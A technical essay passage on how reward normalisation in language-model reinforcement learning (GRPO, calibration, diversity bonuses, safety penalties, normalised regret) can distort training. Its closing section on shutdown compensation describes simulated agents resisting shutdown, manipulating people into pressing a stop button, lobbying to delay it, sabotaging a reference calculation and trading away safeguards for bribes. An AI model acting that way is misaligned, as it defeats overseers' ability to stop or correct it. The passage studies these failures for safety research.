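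Practical group sizes weaken the effect further. If groups were very large, Bay and Yearick's maths problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with eight answers per group, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, because hard and easy prompts often produce groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a group of up to 16 answers, some right and some wrong, has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most.

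On a single prompt with a fixed correct answer, dividing by a positive number never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The difficulty bias is therefore a mild failure, and may even be what a designer wants. In the simulation, which treated 6,000 prompts as separate one-number models, the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation left out the competition between prompts in a real language model, where a gain on one can come at the expense of another.

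Dividing by the standard deviation can do more damage when scores come from a reward model, which gives answers slightly different scores. Scores of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. If the small differences in the first group are only noise, the model learns from that noise as strongly as from the real differences in the second. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division raises the minimum noise in a prompt's update in inverse proportion to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

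*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving out the division by the standard deviation when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended writing and conversation. This raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6% and made its answers slightly more varied. It made little difference on maths problems with an exact checker.

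### The case for keeping the division

The main defence of dividing by the standard deviation is that it helps set step sizes. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the curvature of a prompt's success rate, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the model changes, is at most a constant times the variance of the prompt's rewards. A large step is therefore safe when the rewards vary little, because the slope stays nearly constant, but it may overshoot when they vary a lot. The division lengthens the steps for low-variance prompts relative to those for high-variance prompts.

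From this they derive a better guarantee on training speed with the division than without it, provided that the standard deviation, averaged over all prompts and training steps, is below 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5). The proof assumes a simplified model, exact updates, a single correct answer to each prompt, and prompts that don't interfere with one another. Ge and colleagues checked the last assumption during a real training run and found that the updates for different prompts were almost independent at first but increasingly interfered with one another.

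Their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model support the defence. On grade-school maths problems, the versions with and without the division performed similarly for the first 100 steps, when the prompts that produced any update had similar success rates. By step 300, the version with the division led on the training problems by about 3 points on the easier ones and 7 on the harder ones. It also beat a version that divided every prompt's advantages by a single standard deviation computed for the whole batch, which does not change the balance between prompts.

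At 7 billion parameters, dividing by the standard deviation helped in a single run on a harder set of training problems. On a set that the model could already mostly solve, the versions with and without the division ended up statistically indistinguishable over three runs.

The larger steps that Ge and colleagues defend come from the same extra weight that Liu and colleagues criticise. This weight affects only how fast the model learns if it can eventually solve every prompt, but it also affects which prompts the model ends up solving if they compete for its capacity. Ge and colleagues offer a variant that keeps each step's adjusted length but removes the extra weight on average. It selects each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation, so the two factors cancel and the expected update is again proportional to the true one.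 This variant did slightly better than the others on the mostly solved set.

*GDPO* (2026) gives a practical argument for dividing by the standard deviation. When trained on several rewards at once, a small tool-calling model produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time with the division and never without it. *Part I* (2025), however, reports an argument for normalising over the whole batch instead of within each prompt. The argument is that optimising too hard within a single prompt may encourage the model to exploit flaws in the reward, especially when its answers to that prompt are all alike.

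### When the outcome involves chance

So far the correct answer has been fixed. Now suppose the model must state the probability of an event, such as a particular result of an experiment. A common reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. An honest forecast maximises this reward on average. If an event happens 80% of the time, a model does best by answering 80%.

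Dividing by the standard deviation can destroy this property, because every answer in the group is scored against the same outcome, and the spread of the rewards depends on that outcome. Suppose two answers forecast 80% and 90% for an event whose true chance is 80%. The 90% forecast scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't, but the division makes the gain and the loss equal in size.

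| Advantage of the 90% forecast | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.06 | −0.35 | −0.02 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a severe failure here, because it makes training favour the bold forecast when training would otherwise correctly favour the honest one. The same thing happens with any two forecasts for this event, so nothing stops the model from moving to the highest probability it can state.

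In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation preserves the relative sizes of the differences within a group but still removes the difference in scale between the two outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec describe how this effect reinforces itself. While the model's forecasts are spread evenly over all probabilities, the rewards vary about equally whether or not the event happens, and the division does little harm. As the forecasts become concentrated at high probabilities, the rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it, which pushes the forecasts higher and widens the imbalance. Between forecasts of 80% and 90%, the difference in reward is about 6 times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Between 95% and 98%, it is about 29 times as large.

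They first tested this with a toy model that chose one of 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" outcomes. With GRPO, the model ended up answering 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments as the outcomes. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's probabilities and how often the events happen.

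| Method | Toy questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods got almost the same share of yes-or-no predictions right, 75% on the toy questions and 67% to 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already warned that dividing by the standard deviation within each question hides the rare, large penalties that teach a forecaster to be cautious.

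Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*AlphaBet*, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger system, a 106-billion-parameter model that searches the news before it forecasts. They trained it with and without division by the standard deviation, under two scoring rules. Under both rules, the division made the model's probabilities steadily worse as training went on, though the model picked the right outcome about as often with it as without it.

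They also worked out the effect of the division when a question has more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, training moves the forecast towards a target found by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rewards spread twice as widely under the second and third outcomes as under the first, the target is 67%, 20% and 13%. With other spreads, the division could instead make the forecast too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, it made the forecasts too extreme.

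### When an answer's reward depends on the other answers

Models trained only for correctness tend to repeat the same answer. To prevent this, developers have started to reward answers for differing from the rest of their group, or to reward the group for covering a range of views. Each answer's reward then depends on the other answers, so subtracting the mean is no longer harmless, because RLOO's formula requires the other answers' rewards to be independent of the answer being scored.

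Gao and colleagues prove what happens instead. The expected update follows the slope of

(the answer's own reward) + α × (its effect on the total reward of the other answers).

To maximise the group's average reward, α must be +1, which gives each answer full credit for raising the others' rewards. With GRPO or RLOO and G answers, α is instead −1/(G − 1). Because this value is negative, training favours answers that lower the rewards of the rest of the group. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, in which a player gains as much from a rival's loss as from playing better.

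The effect is strongest with two answers. If two equally good answers each get a bonus for differing from the other, either both earn it or neither does. Their rewards are therefore equal and both advantages are zero, so the bonus has no influence on training, however large it is. With more answers, a bonus for differing from each other answer keeps some of its proper weight, but always less than half. It keeps a third with four answers and three sevenths with eight.

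Gao and colleagues tested this on opinion surveys. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had to answer each question as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers over many attempts would match the spread of opinion there. The reward for an answer was twice the share of survey respondents who gave it, minus the share of the model's other answers in the group that matched it. On average, this reward is highest when the model's answers match the survey.

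Suppose 60% of people answer A to a question and 40% answer B, and the model answers it twice. If both answers are A, each earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and if both are B, each earns 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The advantages are zero in both cases because the two answers earn the same reward. If one answer is A and the other B, they earn 1.2 and 0.8, so A gets an advantage of 0.2 and B gets −0.2. Training therefore never favours B, and the model ends up always answering A.

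The trained model did almost exactly this. With two answers per group, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer on 97% of the test items. GRPO also raised the model's error on new questions, measured as the squared distance between its answers and the survey, from 0.20 before training to 0.49.

| Error after training | 2 answers per group | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
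| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Larger groups prevented the collapse but barely improved on the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help either, and gave an error of 0.51 with two answers. Setting α to 0, which removes the comparison within the group, reduced the error to 0.13. For this reward, subtracting the group mean was therefore worse than subtracting nothing. With two answers, it also left the model further from its target than no training would have, which is another severe failure.

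The correction in the second row of the table, Team-GRPO, sets α to +1. It gives each answer the advantage

G × (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without that answer).

The second mean doesn't depend on the answer, so the baseline theorem applies again. If the reward compares answers in pairs, the trainer already has the numbers it needs. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the trainer needs another judgement for each answer left out. With two answers per group, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Gao and colleagues subtract an estimate based on the other answer and the rest of the batch.

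A designer can sometimes get the same result by enlarging the bonus. If the bonus depends only on how much each pair of answers differs, multiplying it by 3 corrects GRPO with four answers per group, and multiplying it by 7/3 corrects it with eight. No multiple works with two answers. No multiple exactly corrects a reward that multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others, the kind used in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Even so, Gao and colleagues calculate that GRPO with that kind of reward would reach 83% of Team-GRPO's objective with two answers and 96% with eight.

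They also trained the model with a reward of this kind on open-ended requests. With two answers per group, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.3 to 2.7, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO chose 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the one trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes. A developer who looked at one answer at a time would have preferred the GRPO model, whose first answers averaged 9.0 on the benchmark's quality scale, against 8.5 for Team-GRPO. Its first answers scored higher because it had concentrated on its single best answer to each request.

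## What goes wrong when scores are rescaled by an estimated best and worst?

Dividing by a group's standard deviation puts scores on a common scale without any estimate of the best possible result. The normalised return does use such an estimate. If V is the value a system attains, B the best achievable value and W the worst, then

N = (V − W) / (B − W).

Normalised regret is 1 − N, or (B − V)/(B − W). W is as hard to find as B, because it is the value of the worst possible policy.

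Errors in B and W can change how policies rank across tasks, but not on a single task, as long as the estimated best stays above the estimated worst. A small error in B changes the rescaled score N by about −N × error/(B − W), and a small error in W changes it by about −(1 − N) × error/(B − W). Errors in B therefore matter most for systems that do well, and errors in W matter most for systems that do badly. Both effects grow as the gap between B and W shrinks. The table shows the effect of underestimating the best by 0.5 for a system that is truly 60% of the way from worst to best.

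| True gap | Estimated gap | Normalised return (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −2.40 |

In the last row, the estimated best is below the worst, so the scale is reversed and better policies get lower scores. This failure is severe, even though the same error hardly matters when the gap is 10.

A less extreme change in an estimate can also reverse the order of two tasks' scores. The system from the opening example scores 0.6 in task A and 0.75 in task B. If the designer estimates B's worst return as 2 instead of 0, the system's score in B drops to (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, and A now looks like its better task.

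### Combining a task reward with a safety penalty

Developers often train a model on several rewards at once. They can add the rewards and then normalise the total, as ordinary GRPO does, or normalise each reward before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* normalise each reward first, so that one with large values doesn't dominate the total. Both approaches use the group's mean and standard deviation instead of an estimated best and worst, but the choice of scale matters in the same way.

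Suppose an agent attempts a task four times. Success earns 1 point and a safety violation costs 10.

| Attempt | Task reward | Safety penalty | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, violates | 1 | −10 | −0.89 | +0.73 |
| Fails, violates | 0 | −10 | −1.10 | −1.58 |
| Fails, safe | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
| Fails, safe | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.42 |

The designer wanted a violation to outweigh ten successes. Normalising the two rewards separately discards their sizes, so training favours the unsafe success over the safe failures, even though every reward is correct.

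A designer can apply weights after normalising instead. In this group, any weight above about 1.15 on the safety term ranks the safe attempts highest again. But the weight now applies to standard deviations rather than points, so its effect depends on how common violations are. With a weight of 1, a violation lowers an attempt's score by 2 relative to a safe attempt if half the group violates, and by about 8 if one attempt in 64 does. The spread of a reward also changes during training. In a tool-calling run described in *SAW* (2026), the relative variation of the correctness reward fell almost to zero early on, while the format reward's relative variation stayed much higher.

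The main argument for separate normalisation is that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer leads by one reward or by both. Separate normalisation doubles the advantages in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that it can also give different advantages to two answers with equal totals. That is useful if the total was a crude summary, but it overrides the designer's choice if the total expressed a deliberate trade-off.

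Weights can also have less effect than designers expect. In one *GDPO* experiment, a maths model received one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

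### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a limit, such as violations in at most 1% of episodes. The algorithm raises the penalty's weight, called a multiplier, while violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they don't. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that this works badly if the trainer adds before normalising. Measured in standard deviations, a constraint's effective weight is then

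multiplier × (spread of the constraint / spread of the combined score),

which shifts from group to group even when the multiplier stays still.

Whether this is a distortion depends on the unit used to measure the trade-off. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shared divisor preserves the direction of each group's update and changes only how much the group counts relative to others. Measured in points, the trade-off within a group stays exactly as the designer set it. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original objective. Their case for it is stronger for constrained training than for fixed penalties, because an adjustable multiplier corrects automatically, which makes a predictable effect more important than an exact weight.

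They tested both versions in three settings. In one, a 10-by-10 grid, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Adding before normalising pushed violations close to zero early in training and kept them there, although the multipliers were small. Normalising separately let violations rise towards the limits and gave more consistent results over five runs.

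In the second setting, a 3-billion-parameter model planned routes for a simulated car, and adding first caused the opposite error. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model missed the target while its progress along the route kept improving. The table gives the benchmark's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision.

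| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed equal weights, added first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Fixed equal weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Limits, added first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Limits, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Limits, PPO with a value network | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate normalisation helped in each pairing, but replacing fixed weights with limits helped far more. With fixed equal weights, the model drove worse than it had before training.

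The third setting was grade-school maths, where the main reward was for short answers and correctness was one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of answers correct with separate normalisation and 73.1% with adding first. The answers from adding first were less than half as long. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate treatment to the task reward and safety cost of robot policies.

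Hu and colleagues keep the designer's weights and change only the divisor, making it depend on how strongly the rewards rise and fall together, not on how large they are. They trained agents to complete users' tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools, then tested them on a benchmark not used in training. Training with ordinary GRPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's success on tasks without attacks from 65% to 30%, while training with the new divisor reduced it only to 60%. On another benchmark, the new divisor led to attacks succeeding 6.2% of the time instead of 13.5%. Separate normalisation is therefore not required for a better balance between usefulness and security.

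### Giving more weight to rewards with room to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the normalised return itself to set weights. They normalise each reward separately, then multiply its weight by (1 − s)^γ. Here s is the reward's current average, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1, and γ controls how strongly the weight falls as s rises.

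Suppose the format reward averages 0.9 and the correctness reward averages 0.4. With γ = 1, their weights become 0.1 and 0.6. If a well-formatted wrong answer has advantages of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness, its total is +1 under equal weights but 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15 under the new weights, so training now discourages it.

The designer knows the bounds of such a reward, but the best achievable average may be lower than the upper bound. If many problems need long solutions, a model might never average more than 0.7 on the length reward without giving wrong answers. The formula would then keep giving length a factor of at least 0.3, even after the model has nothing useful left to gain. Wang and colleagues call the gap between the current average and the upper bound nominal headroom, and the gap between the current average and the best achievable average optimisable headroom.

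In one comparison, their method raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 22.8% with *GDPO* to 26.6%, with answers about 38% longer. They also tested a faulty reward by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses. This makes the length objective look less satisfied and can make the reward more variable, even though the responses' actual lengths haven't changed. Training with correct rewards had improved accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. Corrupting 10% of length rewards lowered accuracy by less than half a point for every method. At 30%, their method lost 2 to 3 points, *GDPO* lost 5.9, and DVAO, a method that sets weights by the variance of each reward, lost 10.2, nearly its whole gain. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that an error with little effect at one rate can remove nearly all the benefit of training at three times that rate.

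### Where is the zero of an uncertain reward?

So far the designer has known which rewards to combine. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. Several reward functions may fit that evidence, and a cautious robot can find each plan's lowest score under any of them, then choose the plan for which that score is highest.

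The choice then depends on where each function has its zero. Suppose a robot can take route X or route Y.

| | Route X | Route Y | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 10 | 6 | |
| Reward function 2 | 1 | 4 | |
| Worst score | 1 | 4 | Y |
| Function 2 with 10 added | 11 | 14 | |
| New worst score | 10 | 6 | X |

Adding 10 to every score under function 2 doesn't change which route scores highest under that function, or by how much. But it reverses the robot's choice, because the robot compares scores between functions. Evidence about which plans the designer prefers can't show which choice is right, because it gives no information about the constant.

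The robot needs a common reference point. It could set each function to zero at the starting state or at the result of a default plan, but this brings back the difficulties of choosing an impact baseline. It could also subtract each function's best achievable score, which turns the rule into minimax regret. Route X then has regrets of 0 and 3, and route Y has regrets of 4 and 0, so the robot chooses X, and adding a constant to either function doesn't change that. But the robot has to estimate the best scores. If it overestimates function 2's best score by 1.5, X's worst regret rises to 4.5 while Y's stays at 4, so the robot chooses Y instead.

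Subtracting the best score doesn't fix the scale either. Doubling every score under function 2 raises X's worst regret to 6 and also makes the robot choose Y. Two common remedies are to divide each function's scores by their range (the best score minus the worst) and to divide them by their standard deviation over all options. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have defended dividing by the standard deviation when comparing moral theories.

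The two can disagree. Suppose a robot has 100 options and considers function 1 80% likely and function 2 20% likely. Function 1 gives 10 points to 50 options, 0 to 49 and −90 to the one catastrophic option. Function 2 gives 10 points to 50 options and 0 to the rest. Plan P earns 10 under function 1 and 0 under function 2, while plan Q earns 0 under function 1 and 10 under function 2.

| | Expected score of P | Expected score of Q |
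|---|---|---|
| Divide by range (100 and 10) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Divide by standard deviation (10.7 and 5) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

When scores are rescaled by the range, one catastrophe that neither plan involves makes every other difference under function 1 very small, so the robot picks Q. An error in estimating how bad that catastrophe is would affect every choice. The standard deviation is less sensitive to one extreme option, but it depends on how the designer counts options. If 20 of the 100 options were versions of the catastrophe and the rest were split evenly between scores of 10 and 0, function 1's standard deviation would be about 38 and the robot would pick Q after all.

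### Choosing training data by excess loss

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they mix data from several sources. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the data, and some text is inherently harder to predict. Suppose the loss is 3.0 on source X and 2.0 on source Y, but the lowest achievable losses are 2.9 and 1.2. A trainer who favours the source with the highest loss will choose X, where the model can improve by only 0.1. A trainer who uses excess loss, meaning the loss minus the lowest achievable loss, will correctly choose Y, where the model can improve by 0.8.

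*DoReMi*, published by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues in 2023, estimates the lowest achievable loss with a small reference model. It then trains a second small model, giving more weight to sources where that model's loss exceeds the reference model's, and uses the resulting proportions to train a large model. The estimate is too high wherever the reference model learned poorly. If the reference model only reached a loss of 2.0 on source Y, the excess there appears to be zero and Y loses its priority, although it has the most room for improvement. PAIRED has the same weakness when its second solver hasn't learned to use keys.

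*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference model. Its sampler takes each source's recent average loss, adds an allowance for sources it hasn't sampled lately, and picks the source with the highest total. The allowance matters because the worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning and 20 times in reinforcement learning.

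They define regret as the model's loss on its current worst source minus the lowest worst-source loss any single model could achieve. The second term is the same for every source, so it cancels when the sampler compares them and nobody has to estimate it. But the sampler then can't distinguish a source the model has neglected from one that is simply unpredictable. In the example above, it would keep returning to source X.

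### What a bound on normalised regret promises

Researchers also use normalised regret in guarantees about learned reward functions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between two reward functions. It first removes differences that can't affect how policies rank, then rescales each function and measures the difference that remains. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version in which the distance is 0 when the two functions rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance near 0.5.

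Suppose a system switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as its old one. Skalse and colleagues prove that its loss in true value is at most

U × (best true value − worst true value) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance always means that some such switch would do real harm.

Rescaling makes the guarantee relative to the range between the best and worst values. If the best achievable value is 10 and the worst is a catastrophe at −1,000, a normalised regret of 1% permits a loss of 10.1 points. A policy worth −0.1 would meet that standard, although it is worse than one that earns nothing. If the worst value were even lower, the same 1% would permit a larger loss in every ordinary decision.

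Measuring the distance introduces further errors. In 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 to 0.87 between regret and two versions of their distance, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two functions whose true distance was 0, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. They suspect the estimate was too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always increases the result. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order, but a designer couldn't use them in the bound.

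A low error on test data is a weaker guarantee than a small distance. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives one worthless action a value slightly above 1, the true value of the best action. If that action makes up one in 1,000 data points, the average error is about 0.001. A system that maximises the learned reward will always take that action, so its normalised regret is 1. Lukas Fluri and colleagues generalised this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution, but that for any fixed level of error, some distributions permit high regret.

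Experimental results are consistent with this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy can have quite different regrets. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), one reason is that benchmarks may contain very different responses from those the policy produces during training.

Low normalised regret doesn't even guarantee good choices on the task itself. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses 1 − V/V*, which takes zero as the worst value and requires V* to be positive. For a choice between two actions, this equals the probability of choosing the worse one times the difference between their success rates, divided by the better rate. If the actions succeed 50% and 49% of the time, a system that always chooses the worse one has a regret of only 2%. With success rates of 50% and 10%, the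 same regret means that the system chooses the worse action 2.5% of the time.

### Performance gap recovered

Some evaluations use a normalised score with an estimated ceiling. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's imperfect labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured

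performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. If better training on correct labels would have reached 90%, the true figure is 50%. On tasks where people can't provide correct labels, nobody can measure the ceiling at all.

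A wrong ceiling doesn't affect the comparison of two methods on one task, but averages over tasks inherit the problem of small gaps:

| | Supervisor | Ceiling | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | 70% | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| Wide task | 60% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Average gap recovered | | | 112.5% | 87.5% |
| Total gain / total gap | | | 33% | 76% |

Method 1 has the higher score on the usual average because the one point it gains on the narrow task counts for more than the ten points it loses on the wide one. Dividing the total gain by the total gap reverses the result, as would raising the narrow task's ceiling from 71% to 73%.

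## Can a system move the reference value it is judged by, or profit from its errors?

The errors described so far came from the designer's methods. A system whose actions affect the reference value can also create errors in its own favour and benefit from errors it did not cause, and shutdown compensation allows both.

### Paying a system to accept shutdown

A system that earns reward by continuing has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator. The AI would gain by seizing the detonator unless it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, so Armstrong proposed adjusting its reward until it did. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple version in which the system acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the system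 acts again. If they press it, the system receives

payment = E[task value | no press] − E[shutdown value | press].

The first term replaces what the system loses by stopping. The second cancels anything it would gain from the shutdown itself.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 0, and people will press the shutdown button half the time. The system can disable the button or trick someone into pressing it, and either action lowers its score by 0.2 points.

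| Payment | Leaves the button alone | Disables it | Gets it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

If the reward for shutting down is 9, the system resists shutdown, and if it is 11, the system seeks shutdown. Only errors above 0.4 in this reward change its behaviour here, because tampering reduces the system's total reward by 0.2 and affects the outcome half the time. Soares and colleagues note that the reward for shutting down must be more accurate as manipulation gets easier.

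Too large a reward for shutdown can be dangerous as well as wasteful, because a system that cannot reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adds that a large reward shuts down systems that work properly. In Carey's example, 90% of systems have the right reward function, but people gain nothing from any of them. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, nevertheless defends building AI that seeks shutdown and argues that designers can overcome the problem of manipulation.

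Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the effect of wrong payments. An agent runs a factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 points for each one. It earns 1 point for each electric car throughout. At each step, the agent can make ten cars, or make nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a payment, it lobbied for a later press. Holtman also varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2 points, lobbied for an earlier press when it was above 2, and didn't lobby when it was exactly 2.

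A designer can't fix in advance the reward that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown, because the amount needed can change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an indifferent agent that wins the lottery and suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. Holtman's agent therefore calculates the reward when people press the shutdown button, as the value of continuing from that moment minus the value of the task it must do after the press. With this reward, the agent did not lobby, however effective lobbying was. When Holtman set the reward to only 90% of the correct amount in a related test, some lobbying returned.

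### Raising the payment

The payment in the formula depends on what the system does beforehand, so the system can increase it. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A system that just watches expects 5. Suppose it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task value given no press rises to 10. The system collects 10 after heads and a payment of 10 after tails. It has doubled its expected score without changing the coin's odds, by changing which outcomes count towards the reference value.

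Armstrong's version limits this by tying the shutdown to an event whose probability the system can't change, such as a quantum measurement, so the system can't make the event depend on the coin. Armstrong also warns that if the system becomes certain that the shutdown will happen, the value "given no shutdown" is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero. Holtman ran into this problem when testing the formula of Soares and colleagues in a simulator.

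Holtman bases the compensation for shutdown on what the system could still earn when the button is pressed, so the system doesn't recover what it has already lost on a bet. In one test, the agent could build an arm to press its shutdown button without using any resources, and could bet a step's production at double or nothing. Under the formula of Soares and colleagues, it bet even when its chance of winning was 30%. Under Holtman's, it refused the bet when its chance was below 50%. At better odds it took the bet and let the arm press the button after a loss, which still counts as causing its own shutdown. Holtman's remedy is to make such an arm require a lot of resources to build.

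But the agent found another way to raise Holtman's payment. The payment is the value of continuing minus the value that a hypothetical agent with only the post-shutdown reward function would achieve. If continuing is worth 10 and the post-shutdown task is worth 4, the payment is 6 and the total is 10. The agent builds a device that sabotages production if it detects the hypothetical agent's reward function. The device never activates in the real factory, but it lowers the calculated value of the task from 4 to, say, 1. The payment rises to 9, and the agent still earns the real 4, for a total of 13.

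Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". In the simulations, agents that could build the device did so and then lobbied for an early press. Holtman discovered the problem when a proof required the extra assumption that the world behaves the same whichever reward function the agent has. The fix is to calculate both values for an agent physically identical to the real one, so the device has nothing to detect.

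### What an exact payment leaves out

Even a payment calculated without estimation error can reward dangerous behaviour. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery and can choose whether the machines will obey a shutdown command. Suppose making them obedient lowers the task's value from 10 to 9.9, while disobedient machines would cause damage of 1,000 in a shutdown. With disobedient machines, the payment is 10 + 1,000, which covers the damage and leaves the agent with 10, compared with 9.9 if the machines are obedient. The agent therefore builds disobedient machines, and would do so however small the saving or large the damage.

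Holtman replies that part of the problem lies in the model Soares and colleagues used, in which nothing in the world can alter the agent's reward function. In Holtman's model, the function is part of the world, so the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that applies after shutdown. Still, the agent removed its own payment rule in exchange for a bribe of six petrol cars, then lobbied to delay the press of its stop button. With an added penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refused until the bribe reached 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself and leave it open to blackmail.

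Protecting the reward function doesn't protect the equipment needed after shutdown. The agent would not give up even one car to save its ability to make electric cars later. Holtman added another large penalty for letting the value of the post-shutdown task fall too low. The agent then made that sacrifice and avoided building an unstoppable petrol-car line. It would still have no reason to make a line for petrol engines stoppable, because the reward function counts only finished cars.

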